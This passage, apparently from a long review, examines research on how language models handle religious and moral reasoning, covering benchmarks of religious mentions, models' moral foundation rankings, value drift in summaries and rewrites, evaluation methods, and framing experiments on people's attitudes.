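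The answer also shows how hard it is to count mentions of religion. It ends by suggesting that someone with serious regrets talk to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The scoring instructions give 1 point for a passing mention in a list of options, and "spiritual advisor" seems to qualify, yet the paper presents this answer as a 0. It is one of only two answers the paper uses to illustrate the problem.

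The other question is "How old is the universe?", which GPT-5.4 answered with 13.8 billion years and a short account of the evidence. The researchers object that the answer left out creation narratives and the long debate between science and religion. But someone who asks for the universe's age is probably not asking about that debate, and it would be strange to call the answer biased for being short.

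In other respects the scoring was generous. The instructions list "moral laws" among religious ideas, and the paper gives meditation as an example of a religious practice, although many atheists meditate. An answer that recommended meditating before a difficult conversation might therefore count. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was also one of the 27 models, so it graded its own answers too. The researchers say future work should test how reliable such judges are.

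### What people expected

The researchers surveyed 1,125 people in the United States to find out whether 8.4% is low. Each person read ten questions from a pool of 343 and rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was around 3 ("maybe") for most kinds of question. Religious people gave higher ratings than others, but even people with no religion gave moderate ones.

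Across the 343 questions, the correlation between people's ratings and the models' behaviour was 0.257, so people's expectations account for only about 7% of the variation in the models' scores. The correlation would be much higher if models brought up religion mainly where people expect it. However, people's average ratings did not differ much from one kind of question to another, which makes a strong correlation hard to get.

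The survey also asked people to imagine a conversation between "two ordinary people". A woman who asks her neighbour how to forgive her sister may well expect to hear about God, especially if she and the neighbour attend the same church. She may not expect or want this from a chatbot that knows nothing about her. The survey measured what people expect, which is not always what they think is best.

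The main difficulty is that the researchers chose the final 150 questions from a pool of 343 by keeping those with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers. A model that mentioned religion in response to the other 193 would get no credit. The benchmark can still show whether one model mentions religion more than another, or whether a new version has improved. But the 8.4% comes from questions the researchers picked because models did badly on them, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots mention religion in moral advice generally.

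The pool of 343 questions was itself far from a random sample. The researchers started with about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT. They used two language models, first a version of Qwen and then GPT-5, to find questions for which a good answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. They selected 205 of these by hand and added 138 from religious materials, universities and a Jewish non-profit organisation. In the final set, 109 questions came from real conversations and 26 from Latter-day Saint materials.

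GPT-5 helped to pick the questions by judging whether religion belonged in a good answer, and was later one of the 27 models tested, most of which rarely mentioned religion. So the models may well be able to recognise that religion is relevant if someone asks them to look for it, even though they don't usually bring it up themselves.

The two filters also removed any question that used explicitly religious language, because the researchers wanted to know whether models would bring up religion unprompted. AllFaith therefore cannot show how models respond when a Catholic asks about Catholic teaching or a Muslim asks about ribā.

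The paper also contradicts itself about when models mention religion. According to its abstract and discussion, they do so more readily for abstract questions about death, truth and meaning than for practical ones about grief, marriage or addiction. But in the results section, grief is among the higher-scoring topics, and meaning and purpose are among the lower-scoring ones. The two passages use different category names, so the questions may have been sorted in different ways. Until this discrepancy is explained, the paper's conclusion that models treat religion as philosophy rather than as practical help is not safe to rely on.

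### Purity in last place

How often a model mentions religion doesn't establish whether it shares religious values. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked models about their values directly. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Medium 3.1, DeepSeek V3.1 and Perplexity's Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. In one prompt, they asked each model to rank the five moral foundations by ethical importance.

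Five of the eight models gave the same order: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity. Claude and Llama put authority above loyalty, and Gemini put fairness above care. All eight put purity last.

A common reason in the models' responses for ranking purity last was that talk of contamination or sanctity can stigmatise outsiders, which is itself an objection about harm. Another explanation for the ranking was that preventing harm and treating people fairly apply to everyone, whereas loyalty, authority and purity depend more on particular groups and traditions. This resembles Rawls's reasoning, but he meant it for citizens making laws together, and the prompt was only about what is ethically important.

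To a religious Jew, a rule is no less serious for belonging to a particular people. She believes God gave the Sabbath to Israel, and she keeps it because she belongs to Israel. If principles are ranked higher for applying to everyone, much of her moral life will fall near the bottom, even if whoever does the ranking has nothing against Judaism.

However, a ranking must put some foundation last, and it doesn't show how far behind that foundation is. Neuman and colleagues note that the models did not reject the lower-ranked foundations, and most stressed that the order could change with context. A model's own ranking is also a poor guide to how it explains other people's views. An anthropologist who cares little about ritual purity may explain a purity law very well, because she knows she isn't explaining her own priorities.

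The models showed a similar preference when they described their own moral development. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral reasoning into six stages, from avoiding punishment up to following universal principles. The models assigned most of their own reasoning to the top two stages and spread human reasoning more widely across all six. Kohlberg placed respect for law and duty at the fourth stage, so someone who obeys a commandment because it is a commandment may rank as less mature than someone who works out a universal principle for herself. Many believers would dispute this ranking before disputing any particular score.

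A wider survey, *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It reviewed studies that gave models psychological tests designed for people, and found that models generally have a rationalist moral profile that focuses on consequences and avoiding harm, and often put fairness first. This support is weaker than it seems because one of the three studies cited for the finding is by Neuman and colleagues. The evidence also comes mostly from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation.

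The review's other findings only partly match secular liberalism. On a widely used questionnaire about basic values, models scored high on kindness and concern for all people, but also on conformity and security. Several studies found that models tilt towards Western liberal values, though the Yi and Llama 3 families were exceptions.

Ye and colleagues also doubt how much such questionnaires reveal. Models tend to choose answers that make them look good, and the values they select often differ from those they express in longer, open-ended answers. These values also change with the user's prompt. In one study, models produced moral arguments that suited the political identity mentioned in the prompt. A believer who first says she is an Orthodox Jew may therefore get an answer that reflects different values from the one she would get by asking her question alone.

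### The same questions in many languages

A Muslim in Cairo will probably ask her question in Arabic, and she might get an answer closer to her own tradition if models learned the values of each language's speakers along with the language. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested whether they do, using questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. In these surveys, people in many countries rate how far various actions can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

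One model, GPT-4o-mini, answered 13 of the questions in the languages the surveys had used in each country. It answered each question ten times per language, and the results were averaged. Its answers varied between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

The model's answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex clustered in every language around the views of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Its answers were stricter than the public's almost everywhere on cheating on taxes, taking bribes and avoiding fares, but generally more accepting of political violence.

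The paper is inconsistent about the first group of questions, which includes several of the subjects religious people most often argue about. It describes the model in its results section as more restrictive than the public outside Western countries. But it states in its discussion that Western publics are more accepting of these behaviours and that the model's answers fall in the Western range. If the discussion is right, which seems more likely, the model must usually have been more permissive than people elsewhere.

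Some of the apparent loss of diversity also comes from the method. Vicario and colleagues calculated one set of answers per language and used it for every country where people speak that language. Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia therefore share one set of Arabic answers, and Spain shares most of its answers with Mexico. The model could not distinguish a Lebanese user from an Egyptian one, although a real user might mention where she lives.

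The study shows that asking in Arabic is not enough to produce Arabic speakers' views, at least with this fairly small model from 2024. It cannot show what vocabulary the model uses, because the prompt asked for only a number. Two people can both rate abortion a 2 for different reasons, one because she believes God forbids killing the innocent and the other because she thinks abortion harms women.

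### Models that favour Catholicism over atheism

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with a prompt in which the user had belonged to one group for their entire life, now felt drawn towards another, and wanted the model's thoughts. The results did not fit a plain bias towards secular values, which would be expected to make models warmer towards someone leaving religion than towards someone joining it.

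The study used 14 groups: twelve religions or denominations, including Jehovah's Witnesses, plus atheists and agnostics. This gave 182 ordered pairs, with a Catholic drawn to atheism counted separately from an atheist drawn to Catholicism. GPT-5.4 scored all 3,640 answers from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement). Six people also scored a sample of 28 answers and mostly agreed with its scores.

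All 20 models encouraged people to join the Catholic Church more than to leave it, and did the reverse for Jehovah's Witnesses. On average, the models also favoured the Bahá'í and Sikh religions and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would support leaving were about twice as high for atheism as for Catholicism, and the odds that it would support joining were 17% lower.

Models tended to support people who wanted to become atheists as well as those who wanted to stop being atheists, though they supported the second group rather more. This difference does not mean that models are hostile to atheists. The averages also hide large differences between models. For example, Grok 4.20 favoured atheism, and Buddhism did well with Gemini 3.1 Pro and badly with GPT-5.4.

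Grok 4.20 mentioned religion unusually often in the AllFaith tests, yet it favoured atheism when someone asked about changing faith. This is only one model, but it shows why the benchmark should not be read as a measure of sympathy for religion, and why believers should not be reassured by a high rate of mentions or alarmed by a low one.

Israelsen and colleagues do not call every difference a bias. Some religions do not seek converts, and people who leave some communities can lose their families. Several models warned about Jehovah's Witnesses' practice of shunning former members, which is a real reason for caution. The two papers share several authors and funders and come from the same consortium of universities, so they are less independent than papers from two separate research groups would be.

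Earlier research had already cast doubt on whether models are secular. In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models a 16-question Pew Research Center test that sorts Americans by how religious they are. They expected mostly secular results, but most models came out as somewhat or highly religious, and only one landed in the group Pew calls "Solidly Secular". A second test, with 133 statements about particular religions, also produced mostly religious or neutral results.

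The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo and a range of smaller open models, such as Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. Newer models have long since replaced all of them. Some of the questions also make little sense for a machine. The researchers point to "How often do you attend religious services?", which a chatbot can only answer with something false or imaginary. A model may simply give the answer that Americans gave most often in its training data.

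Still, these results are evidence that models aren't simply negative about religion. A believer who asks a chatbot about her faith is more likely to get a polite reply than a hostile one, and the reply may even be encouraging.

### The reasons that models give

Models can encourage religion for reasons that have little to do with its teachings. In one answer from the conversion study, DeepSeek told an atheist drawn to Sikhism that the journey was "a move toward meaning, community, and ethical living". A Sikh might agree, but would probably also want to talk about the one God and whether the gurus taught the truth. Someone who had read only DeepSeek's answer would have more reason to ask whether the local congregation was friendly than whether its beliefs were true.

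In the examples they read, Israelsen and colleagues found that encouraging answers often used the language of authenticity and self-realisation, such as "Trust the longing". Cautious answers relied more on the language of deliberation and trade-offs. One told a user who was considering the Jehovah's Witnesses that other groups could often meet "those needs" with less sacrifice. Both kinds of answer treat a religion as something that may or may not suit the person choosing it.

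Gemini 3.1 Pro went further in its reply to a Hindu who was drawn to the Bahá'í Faith, calling the change "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". Bahá'ís honour Krishna as a messenger of God, so they might say something similar, but many Hindus would not accept that their tradition leads on to a later revelation. That phrase treats the compatibility of the two religions as settled, though someone in her position might want to think about it for some time.

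But models sometimes discuss theology. When GPT-5.4 advised a Protestant who was thinking of joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, it listed disagreements about the Trinity, the divinity of Christ, the Holy Spirit, hell and salvation. It recommended comparing the group's teachings with scripture and early Christian belief. The same model gave the person with a year of mistakes a plan and a rulebook. Only the Protestant had mentioned religion, which may explain most of the difference.

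Llama 4 Maverick similarly suggested that a Catholic with doubts explore them through prayer, scripture and conversations with spiritual leaders. These are only examples, and the researchers did not count how often each kind of reason appeared. So there is some evidence that models use religious vocabulary once the user has raised religion, and some that they fall back on personal fulfilment even then, but no figure for how often either happens.

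Neuman and colleagues recorded the models' reasons more systematically, but for problems unrelated to religion. In one, a man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that would save his dying wife and has to decide whether to steal it. All eight models eventually judged the theft justified. Their main reasons were that life matters more than property, that the wife's right to life takes priority, or that a theft does less harm than a death.

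Aquinas would have reached much the same conclusion for different reasons. He thought that God provides material goods to meet human needs, so a person may take what belongs to someone else to meet their own or a neighbour's urgent and obvious need, if there is no other remedy. He did not consider this theft, strictly speaking.

Under the reasoning most of the models gave, Heinz has to decide whether saving his wife is important enough to excuse stealing, while under Aquinas's he has to decide whether her need is urgent and whether he has tried everything else. If both are true, Aquinas's view is that he has done nothing that needs excusing. A Catholic who had learned only the models' reasoning might go to confession over something that Aquinas did not consider a sin.

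The models also gave reasons other than consequences. Seven of the eight would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Six refused to save the five by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path, while Gemini agreed to push and Mistral declined to choose in either case. Their stated reasons for refusing were that pushing would be direct killing or would use a person as an instrument. Secular ethical vocabulary can readily express absolute prohibitions, and a rabbi who forbids killing one patient to save another would recognise the refusal, though not necessarily every reason for it.

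The five dilemmas in the study are textbook cases, and models have probably seen thousands of discussions of them. A philosophy student would use much the same vocabulary, whatever her beliefs. None of the five concerned worship, food, marriage or burial, where a religious tradition is most likely to have its own reasons. Neuman and colleagues also warn that the models' explanations are generated text and may not reflect how the models arrived at their choices.

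### Training data or post-training

People often explain models' moral vocabulary by saying that most of their training text is secular. This is plausible because so much of that text comes from the internet, but none of these studies measured how much of it was religious, so they do not establish the explanation. Neuman and colleagues point out that companies do not publish enough about their training text to allow a precise comparison.

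Liu and colleagues show how easily guesses about unexamined training text can support either conclusion. They predicted that models would be secular because their training text contained little religious preference. When most of the models turned out to be religious on the questionnaires, the researchers, who had not examined the text, concluded that it must contain a lot of religious material.

GPT-5.4 could list the doctrines that divide Protestants from Jehovah's Witnesses, so its training must have included a good deal of theology. Even an exact count of the religious text in that training would not explain why, when someone asked about a year of mistakes, the model used so little theology and recommended a rulebook rather than repentance.

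The other obvious explanation is post-training, in which companies train a model towards preferred kinds of answer. AllFaith found almost no mention of religion in the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their models should behave. It suggests that the omission was unintentional and arose because companies' incentives and safety policies favour secular, therapeutic or procedural advice. This would explain the answer about mistakes, but it is a conjecture about training methods that the companies have not fully disclosed.

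Israelsen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in their scores came from different sources. The religions involved accounted for about 30%, differences between models for about 15%, and individual models treating particular religions differently for another 21%. They thought the original training text alone would not make models differ this much, so post-training must have played a crucial part.

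But companies also use different training text, and outsiders don't know how different it is. The AllFaith paper itself suggests that Grok may mention religion more because xAI trained it on posts from X, where people often argue about religion. The same group of researchers has therefore used differences between models as evidence for both explanations.

The early models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested mostly scored closest to political conservatives on the moral foundations, whereas the eight newer models ranked the foundations more as liberals do. Ye and colleagues report research in which post-training narrowed the range of values that models expressed. Both findings suggest that companies' later choices matter. But the tests of early and newer models used different questions, and the companies had changed their training text as well as their post-training in the meantime.

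Liu and colleagues further trained GPT-2, an old and small model, on religious books, one tradition at a time, then tested how well it identified hate speech against religious groups. Its score rose from 53 to 62 out of 100 after training on the Bible, and to 67 after the Vedas. This shows that extra training can change how a model handles religious subjects. But they did not train a copy on secular books for comparison, so training on any large body of text might have raised the score. Identifying hate speech is also a very different task from explaining a doctrine.

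A better test would put the same questions to a model before and after post-training, which is possible because some companies release both versions of their open models. The earlier version tends to continue a text rather than answer a question, so researchers would have to present each question as a text to complete, perhaps a letter to an advice column with the reply left blank. They would also need to avoid placing the column in a religious magazine or a secular newspaper, since that alone could determine the vocabulary of the reply.

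The result would matter to a believer who wants her own tradition's reasons. If post-training has only made secular advice the default, she may be able to get those reasons by asking. But if the model never learned them, because her tradition is small or has published little online, asking will not help, and she may get a confident answer based on reasons from outside her tradition.

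## What changes when a model rewrites a moral text

When a chatbot answers an open question, it generates the reasons itself, so a secular answer may only reflect its default vocabulary. When it is asked to restate an argument, the text already contains the reasons and the chatbot only has to keep them. Researchers have tested whether models do this when they summarise, rephrase or correct a text. *Value drift* is a change in the values a text expresses when a model rewrites it.

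None of these tests used a religious argument with its reasons set out, and perhaps no published test has. The closest material is a French government statement on secularism and a collection of Facebook posts, some of which mention religion.

### Twenty summaries of a speech by Angela Merkel

In a 2015 speech, Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, defended her decision to admit large numbers of refugees. She said that Germany could manage it, and that helping people who had fled a war followed from its constitution. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, reports that a research team asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to summarise part of the speech 20 times. Five summaries were faithful or close to it, ten changed the speech's values, and five were irrelevant or made little sense.

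The speaker in one of the ten wanted to limit immigration, partly "for humanitarian reasons". Another said that refugees had often been through terrible situations and deserved help, but that Germany had to decide who came.

A third summary kept Merkel's conclusion but changed part of her reasoning. It said Germany must help exhausted people arriving in overcrowded boats, who would otherwise die, but added that refugees whom Germans treated badly "could become dangerous to us". A German who read only this version might ask whether the country owes as much to a frail widow as to a young man who could cause trouble. Merkel's appeal to the constitution does not raise that question, because it does not depend on how dangerous anyone is.

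Johnson and six colleagues ran these tests in 2021, and the thesis re-examines their original outputs instead of testing a newer model. They used Davinci, the most powerful version of GPT-3 at the time. It had received very little post-training, so it was better at continuing a text than at following instructions. A summary that begins "I am in favor of limiting immigration" reads like the opening of another politician's speech. Nobody can repeat the tests, because OpenAI kept changing the model during them without saying so, and that version no longer exists. A current model would probably do much better with Merkel's speech.

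The results for other texts varied. GPT-3 kept the values of an Australian gun law in four summaries out of six. Of the other two, one blamed the Greens and one warned Australians that the government would end their right to self-defence. In a passage from *The Second Sex*, Simone de Beauvoir mocks the man who wants a woman to resist him just enough to make her surrender flattering. Six of nine summaries missed her point, and one turned the passage into the claim that women like dangerous men.

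GPT-3 did worst on the text closest to religion, part of an official French statement that presented *laïcité*, the constitutional principle of secularism, as a value that unites the country. Only one of GPT-3's 12 summaries kept this meaning. Several others moved the text away from the language of liberty by making secularism a defence against Islam, and one included the claim that many people agree Muslims are a threat to France.

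### Whether the drift was American

Johnson argues that GPT-3 had an "American accent" because 93% of its training text was in English and much of it came from the United States. Johnson's team compared GPT-3's summaries with answers to the World Values Survey, in which about 70% of Americans valued freedom over security, compared with about 51% of Australians. This fits the warning about gun rights, but it does not establish where the warning came from.

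Some of the other results fit less well with the idea that the model favors American values. GPT-3 also badly distorted a speech by Malcolm X, who was American, and produced text so offensive that the team decided not to publish it. French politicians have argued about Islam and *laïcité* since at least 1989, when disputes over headscarves in state schools began, so the model could have learned that connection from French sources. A poorly trained model might also make mistakes that don't consistently favor any one set of values, and readers looking for American values would notice the American ones first.

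The researchers chose texts whose values they expected to clash with common American ones, so the failure rates do not measure how often GPT-3 changed moral texts in general. They defend this choice, comparing their method to beachcombing, and point out that even a rare reversal matters when many people use a model. A believer who asks for one explanation of a doctrine sees only one output, which may be the one in six that reverses the meaning.

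There were no human summaries for comparison either. Half of the English prompts asked for a version suitable for a second grader (age seven or eight), and a teacher explaining de Beauvoir to a child that age would also lose some of the meaning.

### Deciding whether a value has survived

Johnson's team measured drift by reading the summaries and discussing them together. In principle this is the most sensitive method, because human readers can notice irony and changes in the reasons given. But the team members did not score the summaries separately, so there is no figure for how often they would have disagreed.

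Johnson reports that GPT-3 was better at preserving the values of documents that many countries had negotiated, and suggests that the careful, rights-based language of such documents makes those values less likely to shift. If so, a religious argument might lose more in a rewrite than a United Nations declaration would, simply because of how each is written.

One of the two documents was the UN convention on discrimination against women. The excerpt gives men and women the same right to decide on the number and spacing of their children. Johnson counts seven of eight summaries as keeping its values. The eighth was presumably the complaint that the UN's opinions about women "are all bad", so the seven would include "The right to an abortion is a human right", although the excerpt doesn't mention abortion. A Catholic who supports equality in marriage could accept the excerpt and reject that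 summary.

The other document was UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. The excerpt says that everyone involved with AI must obey environmental law and should reduce the harm AI systems do to the environment. Johnson wrote that the model would fail the test if it softened these duties into "a more generic narrative of technological promise". The seven excerpts in the thesis partly replace the duties with claims about AI's benefits. One calls AI "a powerful tool for tackling climate change", and another says its future is bright. Four mention AI's energy use or the need to make it sustainable, but none mentions obeying the law.

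Johnson nevertheless treats this as a case where the values survived. The readers may have asked whether each summary still favoured protecting the environment, which it did. A reader who asks only whether a restated Catholic argument still opposes IVF could likewise conclude that its values had survived.

### Polishing a Facebook post

Most people who ask a model to rewrite a text want it to read better, not to be shorter. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) tested this milder kind of rewriting with GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro. Some prompts asked only for rephrasing or grammar correction, while others asked for more clarity, a more formal style or plain language.

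One of their collections consists of Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had also filled in a questionnaire about the five moral foundations. The researchers could therefore measure whether people who cared more about purity, for instance, used more religious words. They did, though the correlation was only 0.206, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. After the models rewrote the posts, it was almost unchanged at 0.211.

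Two other links were no longer statistically significant after rewriting. In the original posts, people who cared more about purity used more words from a list of sanctity terms, and people who cared more about fairness used slightly fewer religious words.

Religious words and sanctity words may differ because sanctity words are easier to replace, though Sourati and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A model that rephrases a post about going to church can hardly avoid the word "church", but it can swap words such as "pure" and "defiled" for milder ones without changing the subject of the post. The replaced words often express the thick concepts that carry a religious judgment.

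The links that the paper counts as lost did not all disappear. The correlation between caring about loyalty and writing about friends, for example, fell only from 0.075 to 0.060, which would normally still be significant with more than 3,600 texts. The paper also gives this link the same confidence interval as an unrelated one about extraversion, so the figure may be a mistake. For the sanctity link, the main text reports only that it was significant before the rewrite and not after, so the change could be large or very small.

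### Counting religious words

Sourati and colleagues found these links with *dictionaries*, which here means lists of words on a theme. A program counts how many words in a text are on the list and divides that count by the text's length. The method takes little computation, gives the same result every time, and lets anyone check why a text received its score.

It can also miss the loss of a reason completely. Suppose a dictionary contains only "God", "holy" and "Sabbath", and a Jew writes this invented passage:

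> God commanded us to keep the Sabbath holy. So on the Sabbath we may not light a fire, however much we would enjoy one.

A model might restate it like this:

> The Sabbath is a holy day, when we thank God. On the Sabbath we may not light a fire, because everybody needs a rest.

Each version has 24 words, four of which are in the dictionary, so both score one in six. Both versions also forbid the fire, but the reason changes from God having commanded the Sabbath to people getting tired.

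Someone who accepts the first version will want to know what counts as lighting a fire. Rabbis have argued for more than a century about whether switching on an electric light does. Someone who accepts the second could reasonably ask whether a man may light a fire if he finds sitting by one restful. Rabbis don't decide whether an act is forbidden by asking how tiring it is, though rest is also a biblical reason for the Sabbath. Deuteronomy says that servants should rest as their masters do.

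A longer dictionary would not solve the problem, because counting words does not measure how they are connected. If the dictionary included "commanded", the model could write that God commanded the Sabbath because everybody needs a rest, and the count would again not change.

The correlation in the Facebook study is even less sensitive. If a model removed half of the religious words from every post, the people who cared most about purity would still use the most of them, and the correlation would not change. The figure of 0.211 therefore shows that rewriting preserved a difference between people, but not that their posts stayed as religious as they were.

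### Classifiers and similarity scores

Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers (programs that learn from examples to sort texts into groups) to predict from people's posts whether the writer scored high or low on each moral foundation. On a standard measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, the classifiers averaged 0.640 for the original posts and 0.578 for the rewritten ones. Random guessing would have scored about 0.521, so rewriting removed roughly half of the classifiers' advantage over guessing.

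After rewriting, the classifiers' errors also skewed toward predicting that people had strong moral concerns. The model may have made casual posts sound more earnest, though the classifiers' output doesn't explain the shift. The classifiers were also predicting traits of the writers, not evaluating their arguments. When a model corrects a devout woman's grammar and her way of speaking is lost, every premise of her argument may still be intact.

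To check whether the rewritten texts kept their meaning, the researchers used *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text. Texts about similar things usually get similar lists. The researchers scored each original and its rewrite by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Across all the collections, 87% of the scores were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of Reddit stories and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average.

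These scores support the claim that models usually keep a text's content when they polish it. But the highest mark allowed "minor differences" in information, so a long restatement that left out only Aquinas's remark about what generally happens might still receive that mark.

A model can reverse a passage's meaning by adding a single negation. When Johnson's team asked GPT-3 to summarise de Beauvoir in French, it twice returned the passage almost unchanged. The original describes the ideal woman as one who freely submits to a man's domination, but one of the two versions said that she does not. A word count would barely reflect the difference, and a similarity score might not reflect it much more.

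### Using a model as the judge

LLM-as-judge looks better suited to arguments, because a model can process whole sentences and answer questions about them. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) used it in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* to test whether the advice models give reflects the values they state. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini identified which of ten basic values were present in a text. The larger GPT-4.1 then classified the text as encouraging, discouraging or neutrally mentioning each one.

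On 240 examples, the judge's agreement with human readers was about 0.62, measured by kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Two people scored 0.75 with each other on which values were present, and 0.81 when they also had to say whether the text encouraged those values. So the judge was useful, but it agreed with human readers less than they agreed with each other.

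The list of values limits what such a judge can report. The list is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's, and the closest of its ten values to religion is tradition, which covers respect for the customs of one's culture or religion. Both versions of the Sabbath passage would probably count as encouraging tradition. So would a passage praising a man who doesn't believe in God and lights no fire on Saturdays only because his grandmother never did.

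For some of their scores, Rakshit and colleagues also treated an absent value as if the text had mentioned it neutrally. This was reasonable for comparing advice with a list of professed values. In a test of restatements, however, it would hide the omissions the researcher was looking for, since a text that dropped tradition altogether would score the same as one that discussed it without taking sides.

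A researcher could instead ask the judge directly whether two texts give the same reason, but the answer might depend on how the texts or the instructions are worded.

### The same quarrel in the third person

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) examines how much wording affects models' moral verdicts. The study used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in several ways, and four other models assigned fault.

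Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing one sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is hardly more than chance, because rerunning an identical post changed the verdict in 4% to 13% of cases. Changing the narrator's point of view had a much larger effect, changing 24.3% of the verdicts across two versions. One version stayed in the first person but dropped the forum's slang, and the other told the story in the third person about "the main person".

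Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one kept the central moral conflict. Either the models were reacting to something irrelevant, or the rewriting had removed something the two readers did not think to check. The second explanation is plausible because a woman who writes "I told my mother she couldn't come" may sound sorry or defiant, and some of that tone is lost when the rewrite replaces "I" with "the main person".

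Changing the instructions affected the verdicts even more than changing the stories did. In a smaller test, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt or left them out. The versions that kept a fixed format agreed in only 67.6% of cases. These were verdicts about blame, and models may be more consistent when judging whether two texts match. But anyone who uses a model to score restatements would need to try several wordings of the instructions before trusting the result.

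Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the new versions but was not one of the judges. This avoided a common problem, since a model may favour text in its own style, including its own restatement of somebody's argument.

The study also shows how much depends on which details are classed in advance as unimportant. It treats "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" as an attempt to sway the judge, which is fair in a family quarrel. In Islamic law, however, the consensus of qualified jurists is a source of rules, so "the jurists agree" can be a premise. A model that had learned to discount appeals to other people's opinions might remove part of a legal argument.

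### Scoring an argument premise by premise

Rakshit and colleagues devised a measure that could be adapted to arguments. They had GPT-4o reason in several steps before giving advice, then compared the values in its reasoning with those in its reply. *Survival* is the share of cases in which a value from the reasoning also appears in the reply, and *suppression* is the share in which it disappears. *Emergence* is how often a value appears in the reply when it was absent from the reasoning.

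GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. It rarely introduced a value in its advice that was absent from its reasoning, but it did so more often with security and self-direction. Of Schwartz's ten basic values, self-direction is the closest to autonomy because it concerns choosing one's own goals and actions. The result is therefore slight evidence that a model can add the language of autonomy when it writes its final answer. However, the users had asked for advice and had not given the model an argument to preserve.

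The same measures would work for premises. The restatement about discarded embryos kept one of the four premises in the version of the Catholic argument against IVF given earlier, so its survival rate would be 25%, and it added no new premises. The restatement about interest would also score badly on emergence, because it introduced exploitation. Rakshit and colleagues could calculate emergence as a rate because they were looking for only ten values. Nobody can list every premise a model might add, so a scorer would have to count the new ones.

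The percentages would still need interpreting, because a restatement could keep three of four premises and drop the one that decides the hard cases. The request matters too, because believers usually ask a chatbot to explain or clarify a teaching, which gives it more room to add its own reasons than a request to correct the grammar does. Results from polishing Facebook posts may therefore overstate how faithfully models explain a doctrine.

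Scoring a restatement also requires an agreed list of the original argument's premises. This is feasible for *Donum vitae*, which has an official text, but harder for the Islamic ban on interest, because Muslims disagree about whether exploitation is one of the premises.

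## Experiments on how framing changes people's moral views

A chatbot can leave a premise out of an argument without changing what the reader thinks. Researchers measure how wording affects people by randomly assigning them different wordings and comparing their responses. Early experiments used news reports and political appeals, and more recent ones have used text from language models.

*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) describes one of the best-known experiments. Students watched one of two local television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free speech report were more willing to let the Klan rally. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, produced the same result.

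The researchers also looked for the reason. The reports changed how important the students thought public order was, but not how readily free speech or public order came to mind. This is evidence against the explanation that the free speech report simply made students think of free speech.

### A donor card as a sum

Psychologists often describe an attitude as a weighted sum of considerations:

A = Σ wᵢvᵢ

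Here vᵢ is how strongly a consideration counts for or against something, wᵢ is how much importance a person gives it, and A is her overall attitude. On Nelson and colleagues' account, ordinary persuasion changes vᵢ, while framing changes wᵢ. A police chief who tells students that he expects no violence is trying to change what they believe about the rally. A reporter who presents the rally as a free speech issue may make that belief matter less without changing it.

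Suppose a Jewish woman is deciding whether to sign an organ donor card. Her doubt that a brain-dead donor is really dead counts −2, the chance to save a life counts +2, and making her own choice counts +1 (these numbers are invented). At first she gives most weight to the doubt. Then a chatbot explains the Jewish position in terms of saving lives and respecting people's choices, and the weight she gives each consideration changes.

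| Consideration | Value | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt that the donor is dead | −2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Saving a life | +2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Her own choice | +1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Attitude to signing | | −0.5 | +0.8 |

She now leans towards signing, although she has learned nothing about brain death and her doubt is as strong as before. A rabbi could also have moved her towards signing, but by changing her beliefs. If he persuaded her that the donor was almost certainly dead, so that the doubt counted only −0.5, her original weights would give +0.4. Researchers who asked her only whether she would sign could not distinguish the rabbi's effect from the chatbot's.

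A change in weights could also make a question irrelevant to her decision before she has answered it. Suppose she could find out for certain whether the donor was dead. This consideration would count 0 if he was dead and −5 if he was alive. With her original weights, the sum would be +0.7 if he was dead and −2.3 if he was alive, so she would need to know before deciding. With her new weights, the sums would be +1.2 and +0.2, so she would sign either way.

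This depends on the numbers. If taking organs from a living donor counted −7, the second answer would give −0.2 and she would still need to know. Researchers therefore cannot assume that people's weights have changed because their opinions have, or that a question is settled because the weights have changed.

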